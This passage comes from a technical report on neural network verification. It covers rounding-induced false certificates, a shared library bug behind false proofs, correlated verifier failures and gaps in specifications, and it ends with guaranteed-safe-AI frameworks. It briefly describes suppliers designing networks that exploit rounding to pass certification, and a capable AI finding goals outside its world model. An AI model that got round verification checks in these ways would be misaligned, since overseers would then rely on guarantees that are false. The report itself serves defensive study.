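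The extra term makes some true properties unprovable. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each method certified in single precision. For the last column, the certifier also ran the network in double precision and used the measurements to tighten E without losing soundness. HIGGS contains particle-physics data, and the other five datasets contain images.

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With measurements |
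|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| HIGGS | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images contain far more numbers, and the changes that the certificate must cover are smaller in comparison, so the possible rounding error is larger relative to L × ε. Network size does not explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same design and loses about one percentage point.

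ERAN can also account for rounding in the network, but it loses more certified images than Murray's certifier does. Murray tested ERAN's graphics-processor version on the five image sets, and its single-precision mode certified almost nothing on four of them. Even in a more lenient test that undercounted the rounding, the share of CIFAR-10 images that ERAN both certified and classified correctly fell from 41.3% to 3.0%. For Murray's certifier, that share fell from 36.0% to 27.5%. ERAN adds a rounding allowance to each product inside its analysis, and these allowances accumulate through the layers, whereas Murray's certifier adds a single allowance at the end.

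FMIPVerify also makes mixed-integer programming sound for floating-point networks, but its published tests used images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. Murray's certifier handles larger networks but proves only robustness, and only for dense networks with ReLU or similarly simple activations. No tool in these studies both accounts fully for rounding and supports the range of properties and networks that α,β-CROWN does.

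### Changing the program to suit the proof

An engineer can also choose a program that is easier to verify. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which store weights and values as integers or fixed-point numbers. Integer addition is exact and gives the same result in any order if the total fits in the available digits. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is always 1 in 32-bit integers.

Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on hardware but not all of the rounding. The program still has to round its results to fit the format, usually after each layer, and the verifier has to model those steps. The quantized network is also a different function from the original, so it may be less accurate, and a proof about the original no longer applies to it. Still, its behaviour is exactly defined and anyone can reproduce it, which makes fixed-point arithmetic attractive for small networks in safety-critical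 equipment.

If the network has to use floating-point numbers, engineers can fix the processor, the library versions and the order of operations. The verifier then has to cover one way of rounding instead of all of them. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations across different hardware, describes several attempts to make them exactly repeatable. Some use special libraries that always add in the same order, and others log rounding decisions so that another machine can replay them. Both approaches slow the computation significantly and take significant engineering effort.

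A fixed environment also has to follow the rules that the proof assumes. Murray ran the networks through a simple single-threaded program instead of TensorFlow, a widely used library, because TensorFlow replaces extremely small numbers with zero and the main proof doesn't cover that. Murray worked out how to adjust the proof for this, but not for operations that a graphics processor merges into one step. A repeatable program can still be incorrect, since rounding can make it violate the specification every time it runs on the same input.

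### How often rounding matters when nobody is exploiting it

Most of the failures described so far came from people looking for them, so they are weak evidence about ordinary networks trained in good faith. Murray's experiments provide the best evidence about such networks. The 30 false certificates per network were for distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. People normally use distances from 0.141 to 0.3 for the same networks, which are at least 70,000 times larger.

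Murray then tested the certificates that a user would actually request. For every certified test image, an attack searched within the normal distance for another image that the single-precision network classified differently, using only colour values that a standard image file can store. It found none on any of the three networks. The search could have missed some, but the result is plausible because rounding errors would have to overcome both the correct class's spare lead and the slack in the certifier's conservative bounds, and on these networks the errors were tiny by comparison.

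The result changed when Murray altered the networks to make their rounding errors about a million times larger. The handwritten-digit network still classified 98.33% of its test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. The attack now refuted 24 of those certificates. On the altered Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it refuted 204 and 370, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates. A user could not have detected the problem from the accuracy or the certificates. Murray's new certifier certified no images on the altered networks at these distances.

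It therefore matters a lot whether the network's supplier is trustworthy. A company that trains and verifies its own network has little reason to fear rounding of this kind, but a regulator that certifies networks from outside suppliers has more, because a supplier could design a network that exploits the rounding to pass. Jia and Rinard had this situation in mind, as did Zombori and colleagues.

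Murray's reassuring result also may not carry over to complete verifiers. The Lipschitz method is conservative enough to reject many robust images, which leaves room for rounding. A complete verifier can prove a property that holds by one part in a billion, and single-precision rounding could easily reverse that. Manino and colleagues saw rounding-sized discrepancies in the opposite direction when they translated VNN-COMP problems into C. For 2 of the 208 problems with known counterexamples, none of the counterexamples worked in the C program. Nobody had designed those networks to exploit rounding, though the translation may have introduced other differences. The competition's tolerance rule is meant for such borderline cases, but it applies to submitted counterexamples and not to "unsat" results that hold narrowly.

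Engineers can guard against narrow proofs by asking the verifier to prove a slightly stronger property. If rounding can change the difference between two scores by at most δ, they can require the correct class to lead by more than δ. This usually means changing one constant in the specification, and any verifier can attempt it. In the two-neuron network, y never exceeds 1 and the limit is 1.5, so the margin of 0.5 is millions of times larger than a single-precision rounding step. Finding δ is difficult because it has to hold for every input in the region. Jia and Rinard warn that tuning a tolerance can't make an unsound verifier safe against an attacker, and a δ estimated from a few thousand test runs would be open to that objection. For a network trained in good faith, such an estimate with a generous allowance added is still much better than no margin.

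These reassurances also depend on the number format. In double precision, Murray's method and ERAN certified as many images as they did when they ignored rounding. In 16-bit floating point, which many accelerators use for speed, false certificates appeared at distances of up to 0.009, several thousand times larger than in single precision. Neither tool certified any images in that format.

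## How independent the verifiers are

Two of the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, gave false proofs on the same networks because auto_LiRPA mishandled average pooling. Both verifiers compute bounds with this library, which comes from the α,β-CROWN team. An engineer can conclude less from two matching verdicts if such shared faults are common.

An average-pooling layer moves a small window across an image and replaces the numbers inside it with their mean. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far the window moves each time. auto_LiRPA treated the two as equal, which is the default in PyTorch and means that the windows do not overlap. When the stride differed from the kernel size, as when a smaller stride made the windows overlap, auto_LiRPA returned unsound bounds without warning.

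A row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, each between 0 and 1, shows how this kind of mistake can produce a false proof. With a kernel size of 2 and a stride of 1, the layer returns three means: (a + b)/2, (b + c)/2 and (c + d)/2. Suppose the network then adds them up. The total is

*a/2 + b + c + d/2,*

which reaches 3 when all four numbers are 1. A verifier that assumed a stride of 2 would include only (a + b)/2 and (c + d)/2, whose total never exceeds 2. It would "prove" that the total stays below 2.5.

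Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples in four networks with average pooling, and attacks missed at least one counterexample in three of them. The table gives the number of false proofs on those three networks.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | NeuralSAT, splitting inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
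| 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 (100%) | 6 (67%) | 9 (100%) | 3 (33%) |
| 75 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rates in the first row come from a single problem, so most of the evidence is in the second row. On the third network, the tools either found the counterexample or gave no verdict, and the fault was not revealed.

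PyRAT gave no verdict on any of these problems. Marabou gave no false proofs and refuted some of the properties, but Zhou and colleagues report only its average refutation rate over the four networks, 25%. Marabou was given one, nine and ten problems on three of the networks and none on the fourth, so it must have refuted every problem on one network, which the average doesn't identify, and none on the others.

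If an engineer had run α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT on these problems, with the first two splitting on neurons, and accepted the majority verdict, the result would have been wrong on all ten problems that exposed the fault. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have returned "unsat" although the property was false, and PyRAT would have returned no verdict. Even if Marabou had replaced PyRAT and found the counterexample, it would have been outvoted two to one. Only a rule like the one VNN-COMP adopted in 2022, under which a valid counterexample overrides any number of "unsat" verdicts, would have given the right answer.

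Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the developers of auto_LiRPA, who fixed the library. An advantage of sharing code is that this one fix repaired both verifiers once they were updated to the new version.

### The arithmetic of a shared error

A small proportion of shared errors can undo most of the benefit of a vote. Suppose that three verifiers each give a wrong verdict on 1% of problems and that their errors are independent. (These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates.) The majority is wrong if exactly two tools are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

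*3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.03%.*

Now suppose that a tenth of each tool's errors come from a fault common to all three. On 0.1% of problems, all three are wrong together. Each tool also makes its own separate errors on about 0.9% of problems, so the total is roughly

*0.001 + 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001 + 0.00024 ≈ 0.12%.*

The majority is now wrong four times as often, although each tool is as accurate as before. The tenth of errors that the tools share causes about 80% of these wrong majorities. Adding more tools barely helps. With five independent tools, the majority would be wrong about 0.001% of the time, but if all five share a tenth of their errors, it would be wrong 0.10% of the time.

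An engineer is more likely to have two tools and to require "unsat" from both. If each is wrong with probability p, and a share s of those errors is common to both, then the probability that both are wrong is about

*s × p + (1 − s)² × p².*

For p = 1%, this gives 0.01% if the tools share no errors, 0.11% if they share a tenth of them, and 0.50% if they share half. Because of the first term, a second tool can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 1/s, however accurate the tools are. That factor is ten if they share a tenth of their errors and two if they share half.

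### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Verifiers that share no code can still have a nonzero s. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed as a software counterpart to redundant hardware, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote among the versions decides the output. Its strongest reliability claims assume that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in a 1986 experiment, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes and repeats.

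Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from one specification, in Pascal, without communicating. Each version had to pass 200 tests, then ran on a million random inputs alongside a reference program. Several versions failed on the same input significantly more often than independence would predict. The same team later traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometric calculations.

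The experiment covered one fairly small program written by students, so its failure rates are weak evidence about commercial software or verifiers. It also tested only whether failures were independent, not whether voting helps. Hatton later argued that several versions can be more reliable than one even when their failures are correlated.

Eckhardt and Lee's model explains how teams that never meet can still fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that one program fails is E[θ], and the probability that two separately written programs both fail is

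*E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).*

If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would equal the first term alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice two programs fail together more often than independence would imply. Suppose that no program fails on 99% of inputs, and each program has a 50% chance of failing on each of the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were independent, both programs would fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 1% × 25%, or 0.25%, which is a hundred times higher.

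Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

*E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).*

The covariance can be negative. If method A has trouble with only 1% of inputs and method B with only a different 1%, their programs never fail together, which is better than independence. A verifier that uses a different method is therefore valuable only if it has trouble with different problems.

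The model doesn't transfer exactly, because a verifier can return "unknown" and the students' programs could not. A problem that is difficult because it needs millions of splits will usually end in a timeout rather than a wrong answer. The dangerous difficulties are those a developer overlooks, such as a pooling layer with an unusual stride or a property that holds by less than the rounding error. Two teams could easily both get such problems wrong, even if they have never shared code.

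### Programs written by AI agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the same 200-test screen. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. In 146 pairs of versions written in different languages, both versions failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

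The main cause was a geometric shortcut. The specification required testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points. That is the smallest enclosing circle unless the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, in which case a smaller circle will do. The fault in auto_LiRPA also came from a calculation that is right in a common special case but wrong in general.

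Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 across the 17,296 possible groups of three. The worst version failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times, so voting removed most of the errors peculiar to one version. It could not remove shared errors, and at the 95th percentile groups of three failed 419 times, almost as often as single versions, which failed 429 times.

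These results have some bearing on verifiers because Vibecheck's developers built it with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. Vibecheck received no penalties in the 2026 competition, so there is no sign that it copied anyone's mistakes. But if several groups build verifiers this way, their tools could share faults even if they have no code or authors in common. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) argues that separate human teams no longer provide independence, so developers have to create it by varying the model, language and prompts, and then measure whether they succeeded.

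### The same test applied to verifiers

Knight and Leveson's comparison also works on the results for SoundnessBench, the set of networks with hidden counterexamples. With neuron splitting, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave false proofs on 10 of the 206 planted problems. If their errors were independent, the expected overlap would be

*206 × (10/206) × (10/206) ≈ 0.5 problems.*

The other two tools were wrong on the same ten problems. Marabou's 2023 version produced 29 false proofs, none of them on those ten. If its errors were independent of the other tools' errors, the expected overlap with either tool would be about 1.4 problems, so an overlap of zero is unsurprising.

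The closely related pair failed together every time and the more distant pairs never did, which fits the theory. However, the ten average-pooling problems all exposed the same fault, and Marabou's 29 false proofs may come from only one or two. That leaves only a few distinct bugs, far too few to estimate s for either kind of pair.

### What the 2026 entrants share

The tool descriptions collected by Ladner and colleagues show some of what the competition's verifiers have in common. The table leaves out SobolBox, the sampling tool. A dash means the tool's description lists nothing for that entry.

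| Tool | How it computes bounds | Platform | Outside optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds from auto_LiRPA | PyTorch | Gurobi, for some problems |
| NeuralSAT | linear bounds from auto_LiRPA | PyTorch | Gurobi |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds from auto_LiRPA | PyTorch | – |
| Bright | its own version of the CROWN methods | JAX | Gurobi |
| Vibecheck | CROWN-style bounds, zonotopes, star sets | – | Gurobi |
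| nnenum | star sets, zonotopes, CROWN-like bounds | Python | GLPK or Gurobi |
| n2v | star sets, zonotopes, intervals | PyTorch | HiGHS |
| NNV | star sets, with a zonotope filter | MATLAB | – |
| CORA | zonotopes | MATLAB | – |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | Python | – |
| ACT | abstract execution | PyTorch | Gurobi, optional |
| Agate | intervals | JAX | – |

Any list of the code that verifiers share is incomplete because developers don't list everything they use. The NeuralSAT team describes the tool's SMT-style search but doesn't mention auto_LiRPA, a library that α,β-CROWN also uses. Anyone choosing tools from these descriptions might have paired the two as very different methods. The shared library is known because Zhou and colleagues traced the false proofs back to it.

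Six of the twelve tools use the CROWN methods in some form, and three of these call auto_LiRPA. Bright's developers rewrote the methods in JAX, a numerical library from Google. Bright would therefore avoid a coding error in auto_LiRPA but share any mistake in the mathematics. Vibecheck and nnenum combine similar bounds with other techniques. Nnenum began as a star-set verifier, and its team told Kaulen and colleagues that it had added these bounds and the option of using Gurobi over the past few years. Tools that began with very different methods are becoming more similar because their developers adopt whatever works best.

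Some verifiers also share authors or institutions. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook worked on both nnenum and Vibecheck. The same four researchers at Vanderbilt entered NNV and n2v, a Python rewrite of NNV. SuperSimple comes from RWTH Aachen, one of the institutions behind α,β-CROWN. nnenum and NNV come from different universities but use the same published method for passing star sets through convolutional layers. Bak wrote the paper describing that method with Taylor Johnson of the NNV team.

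Gurobi is the most widely used outside program. Four of the tools use it and two more can, though α,β-CROWN needs it only for some problems. A fault in Gurobi could therefore affect several tools that compute their bounds quite differently.

The competition adds two more shared components. One is ONNX Runtime, which is the only check on counterexamples. If it computed a layer incorrectly, the organisers could reject a genuine counterexample and leave a false "unsat" standing, whichever tools were involved. The other is the set of ready-made file readers released with VNN-LIB 2.0. These should prevent most misreadings, but a mistake in one could affect every tool that uses it.

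### The most distant pairs

Of the strong tools compared here, α,β-CROWN and CORA are about the most independent pair. α,β-CROWN propagates linear bounds in PyTorch, while CORA propagates zonotopes in MATLAB, and their descriptions show no common library, optimiser or authors. PyRAT is similarly independent of α,β-CROWN, but it is closed-source, so outsiders can't easily confirm what it contains. NNV also looks independent, but its developers have added a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An engineer should therefore check which method produced an "unsat" before counting it as a second proof.

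Marabou is an SMT solver, so it would add a third family of verifiers. It did not enter the 2026 competition, but engineers can still run it on small ReLU networks. They should check whether either tool in the pair uses Gurobi, because Marabou used it for transformers and α,β-CROWN can use it for small networks.

Two largely independent verifiers can check each other's results only if both finish. They usually do on the 186 ACAS Xu problems, where α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and nnenum each proved all 139 properties that hold, CORA proved 137 and NNV 130. On the larger CIFAR-100 image classifiers, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and PyRAT 88, while CORA has no listed result. In the extreme case, a set of problems about the stability of a drone controller, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties, and each proved 68.

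König (2025) found the same difficulty in an earlier and larger study, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, which ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers. Five of the verifiers, including Marabou, nnenum and VeriNet, run on CPUs and use widely different methods. Of 2,500 problems about ReLU networks that read handwritten digits, 1,913 were solved by at least one of these five, but only 42 by all five. Of 2,500 problems on colour images, 972 were solved by at least one of the five and none by all five. The other three verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, run on GPUs and all combine bounds with branch and bound. Of the digit problems, 2,308 were solved by at least one of the three and 948 by all three.

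The two groups differ in size and hardware as well as in method, and any two of the five tools must have finished on the same problems at least as often as all five did. Even so, the results suggest that similar tools, whose agreement is weaker evidence, tend to finish on the same problems, while the least similar pairs often give the engineer only one verdict.

### What agreement is worth

Agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT is still some evidence that a result is correct. Each tool has its own code for searching and for handling results, so comparing them can expose mistakes in those parts. In 2026, NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on safeNLP, a set of problems about classifying sentences. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple received none there, although all three use auto_LiRPA, so the cause was probably in NeuralSAT's own code. Comparing the tools would have revealed the problem. The result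 is weaker evidence about their bounds, because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 662 false properties in the set and may never have tried to prove them.

An engineer should treat two "unsat" verdicts from this pair as little more protection against faults in the bounds than one. The exception is a network made only of layers on which people have used auto_LiRPA heavily for years, because a serious undetected fault is less likely there. If a network has a new or unusual layer, the engineer needs a tool that doesn't use the library.

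An engineer can also look for faulty bounds without a second verifier. ACT runs sample inputs through the network and checks that the resulting values lie within its computed bounds. In the earlier pooling example, about one random input in seven gives a total above the false limit of 2, so a few dozen samples would almost certainly expose the mistake. The check is weaker when the bounds are loose, because the samples may never exceed a wrong limit.

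Agreement between α,β-CROWN and CORA is much better evidence than agreement between closely related tools, because a coding error in one is unlikely to be repeated in the other. If they shared a tenth of their errors, a second "unsat" result would cut the risk of a false proof about ninefold, compared with twofold for a pair that shared half. Nobody knows the true share for any pair, but it is unlikely to be zero even for the least related tools, since they read the same specification and normally treat the network as computing with exact real numbers.

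## What a verified property contributes to a safety argument

Two verifiers with no errors in common would still use the same specification. If the specification is wrong, both can return a correct "unsat" that has no value. Suppose the two-neuron network has to keep y below 0.5, and the engineer types 5 by mistake. The real requirement fails, since y reaches 1, but every sound verifier returns "unsat" and any certificate will pass its check. If an engineer swaps the input limits, requiring x to be at least 1 and at most −1, no such x exists, so the result is "unsat" for any network.

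An engineer can easily catch swapped input limits, which leave the input region empty, by deleting the output condition and running the verifier again. The verifier should return "sat" if the region contains any input. Only somebody who knows the intended limit can spot a misplaced decimal point.

### From "unsat" to a safe aircraft

The third ACAS Xu property forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, almost dead ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Everything in the table must be true for an engineer to conclude from an "unsat" on this property that the aircraft avoids collisions.

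| What has to be true | Would a second verifier check it? |
|---|---|
| No input in the file's region gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score | Yes |
| The verifier read both files as intended | Partly, if the tools use different file readers |
| The network file matches the program in the aircraft, including its rounding | No |
| The numbers in the specification match the intended distances, angles and speeds | No |
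| A system that obeys the property keeps the aircraft apart | No |
| Sensors, pilots and intruders behave as assumed | No |

The numbers can be wrong because the networks take scaled inputs. The benchmark scales distance by subtracting 19,791 feet and dividing by 60,261, so 1,500 to 1,800 feet becomes roughly −0.3035 to −0.2986. If someone left the distances in feet in the file, the region would describe an intruder more than 17,000 miles away. The verifiers' results could all be correct for that region but would provide no information about the dangerous one.

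Even a correctly encoded property does little to keep the aircraft apart. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, which moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in the second or less before the two aircraft meet. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) counts any horizontal distance under 500 feet as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft have no vertical separation. The property rules out an absurd answer, but the system must turn much earlier to avoid the collision.

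Bak and Tran therefore analysed the closed loop, in which the networks give advice every second, the aircraft turns, and the new positions become the next inputs. They generously assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from the near-collisions to see whether any began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep the search finite, then used the original system to replay each collision they found.

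They usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. When the advice switched, the intruder was passing directly behind the aircraft, and the input for the intruder's angle jumped from −π to π although its position had barely changed. Random simulation would mostly miss such cases. In level flight, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average, nearly all with a slow aircraft and a fast intruder.

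These networks come from an early prototype, so the collisions are weak evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu. But the standard benchmark uses these networks, and its properties don't rule out the collisions.

Bak and Tran also proved safety under narrower operating conditions. A version of the system that rounds its inputs to the grid had no collisions when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The original system had a collision at 964 feet per second. A safety argument based on this proof would need the rounding built into the aircraft's software and a minimum speed in its operating rules.

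### A complete chain of proofs

Cordeiro and colleagues divide this kind of argument into three statements:

1. The network has the property in the specification.
2. Any network with that property behaves as the rest of the system needs, once other code has converted its inputs and outputs to and from real-world quantities.
3. Any component that behaves this way makes the whole system safe.

A neural network verifier proves only the first. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, completed the chain for a simulated car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and its speed can change by up to 1 metre per time step at each step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre of the road with an error of up to 0.25 metres. A small network reads the current measurement x and the previous one y, and returns a change c in the car's sideways speed.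 The network must satisfy

*|c + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever x and y both lie between −3.25 and 3.25.*

The limit of 1.25 follows from the physics. The car's next position equals twice its current position, minus its previous position, plus c, plus the change in the wind. Using measurements instead of true positions adds an error of up to 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind adds up to 1. The car therefore stays within

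*1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres*

of the centre, which is exactly half the width of the road. With a sensor error of 0.3 metres, the total would be 3.15 and the car could leave the road. The verifier's "unsat" would still be correct.

The tool, also called Vehicle, lets the engineer write the property once, in metres. It then produces the scaled query for a verifier and a matching statement for Agda, a proof assistant in which the team proved the rest of the argument. Nobody has to convert the numbers by hand, though the engineer has to trust Vehicle's translation. In 2025, Komendantskaya reported that Vehicle worked with only one verifier, Marabou, and one proof assistant, Agda. She called for links to more tools, including provers that can handle differential equations and probability.

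### What the file formats could not express

Ladner and colleagues note that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own. Comparing two verifiers can reveal that one of them parsed a file incorrectly, but it can't help when the format can't express the intended property.

Version 1.0 of the format assumed one network with one input and one output, and some proposers of problems changed their networks to fit. One problem set asks whether a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft stays close to a linear formula based on its inputs. The format could not easily compare outputs with inputs, so the proposers added connections that copy the inputs to the output. A problem set about database systems involved a larger change. The original design was a tree of small networks in which one network's prediction decided which network ran next. Verifiers could not readily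 handle that switch, so the team trained a single larger network instead, and an "unsat" result for that network does not prove the property for the original tree.

Version 2.0, released in 2026, requires the author to declare the network and the type of number it uses. For the two-neuron network, the main part of a file could be:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
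(assert (<= -1.0 X[0]))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 1.5))
```

The type "real" lets the verifier treat the network as if it used exact arithmetic. An author who wants a proof about single precision writes "float32" instead. Roy and colleagues included "real" because most current tools could not otherwise comply with the standard. By choosing it, the author acknowledges that the result may be unsound for the running program. A file can also declare several networks or two copies of the same one, so an author can ask whether a larger input always gives a larger output. The team formalised the whole standard in Agda, so developers can use it to prove that their tools handle queries correctly.

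Every problem set in the main part of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format, but some tools still fell back on the old one when they couldn't recognise part of the input. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 next year. The group preparing a precisely defined version of the network format had not announced a release date when Roy and colleagues wrote. Neither format can prevent mistakes such as entering 5 when the author meant 0.5.

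### Requirements that are hard to turn into numbers

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting a requirement about the world with a property of lists of numbers. The gap appears even for a yes-or-no question, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The exact specification allows only those two values, but every either-or condition makes verification much slower, so engineers usually allow everything from 0 to 1 instead. A verifier can then report a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer.

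The gap is much wider for language, as the problem set safeNLP illustrates. One of its two networks deals with questions about whether a chatbot is human, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not. The other deals with medical queries. Roughly, each network must classify a sentence correctly however the user phrases it, and nobody can write down every possible phrasing.

The method starts with a sentence in the right class and generates variations by altering characters, changing words, or paraphrasing with the language model Vicuna. Another model, Sentence-BERT, helps turn each variation into a point with 30 coordinates. The specification covers the smallest box that contains all these points, and the verifier has to prove that the network assigns every point in the box to the right class.

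This box can include inputs the requirement doesn't cover and exclude inputs it does. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and almost none of them can correspond to a sentence the proposers generated, so a counterexample near one of those corners may match no sentence at all. The box may also contain a sentence with a different meaning, in which case "unsat" proves that the network misclassifies it. A user may write a phrasing that Vicuna did not generate and that falls outside the box. Sentence-BERT is not part of the verified network, so if it places a new phrasing far from the others, the proof doesn't apply.

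### Specifications that are too strict or too narrow

A specification for images can also treat a reasonable answer as an error. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) looked at counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for image classifiers. In one, the verifier altered a handwritten 0 until the network read it as a 6, and the altered image did look like a 6. The standard robustness property counts this as a violation because the label changed.

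For one classifier of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.03, the verifier found 695 counterexamples. The team had nine other classifiers label each image and counted a label as reasonable if at least three of them chose it. The network's answer passed this test in 48 cases, or 6.9%. Checking the images by hand raised the number to 79, or 11.4%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which doesn't match its counts.) For a classifier of small colour images, a panel of 13 networks accepted 12 of 615 answers, or 1.95%, and checking by hand raised this to 35, or 5.7%. The rate was probably higher for the digits because more of them resemble two digits at once.

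Afzal and colleagues then relaxed the property for the digit classifier to allow any label the panel had accepted for the original image. The classifier's answer was reasonable in only 22 of the 682 remaining counterexamples (3.2%). The verifier also proved 307 images robust, up from 294. A second verifier would not have exposed the original problem, because these counterexamples are valid violations of the property as written.

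A region that leaves out important inputs is dangerous for a safety argument, because the verifier can return "unsat", meaning that the region contains no violation, even if the network fails on the inputs left out. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example. A new photograph of the same object from another angle lies far outside such a region, because most of its colour values differ.

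MetaRoom, a problem set for indoor robots, is meant to avoid this by describing movements of the camera instead of changes to each pixel. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Even if a verifier returned "unsat" on every problem, the results would cover almost none of the movements a real robot makes. Such results are useful for comparing verifiers, but an engineer could hardly use them to argue that a robot is safe.

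### Guarantees for AI systems in general

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar argument for much more capable AI systems. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model. The simulated car has all three on a small scale, and its world model includes the limits on wind and sensor error.

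A certificate is useful in a safety argument because it covers every case in the model, and outsiders can inspect and dispute the assumptions. The world model can set limits on what might happen instead of predicting it. The car's model, for example, limits how fast the wind can change, and the proof holds for every wind within that limit. Engineers could also sometimes avoid verifying a powerful AI by asking it to design a small controller and verifying only the controller. Bak and Tran's results support the method too, because a very simple model of two aircraft was enough to expose collisions that the ten standard properties had missed.

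Critics doubt that anyone can write the necessary specifications and world models outside such narrow settings. Engineers know that wind and sensor error matter to a car, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose assistant could cause harm, or a formula for harm itself. Cautious limits don't solve this. If the model leaves out how people might react to the assistant's advice, the certificate doesn't cover harm from those reactions. If the model allows every possible reaction, almost any advice could lead to harm, so no certificate is possible. Omissions are also more serious when the AI is capable, because it may find a way to reach its goal that the model doesn't include.

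Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly improved verifiers and their connections to other tools. VNN-LIB 2.0 gives queries a precise meaning, and Komendantskaya's work on joining proofs about networks to proofs about whole systems received a grant from ARIA, a British research agency. AI has also made verifiers easier to build, as Vibecheck showed. These advances help most where engineers can state the requirement, as they can for a car or an aircraft. They do much less to address critics' doubts about general-purpose assistants, which still look justified.

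### How far verification reaches in 2026

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The verification problems for it ranged from altering a single pixel to altering all 150,528 colour values in the image. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also covers VGG-16, for which it reports 13.6 million neurons. But it computes bounds, which prove a property only if they are tight enough.

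Larger perturbations are difficult even for small networks. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that classify small colour images and were trained to be easier to verify. With ε = 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0%. With ε = 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first check of a whole language model with 124 million parameters, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). They checked whether the model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when every number representing the prompt changes by up to 0.002. They certified this for 20 of 50 prompts, and for 45 when they compared the top token with only the 19 next most likely ones.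 These are not strict proofs, because the method estimates one error term from samples and doubles it to be safe.

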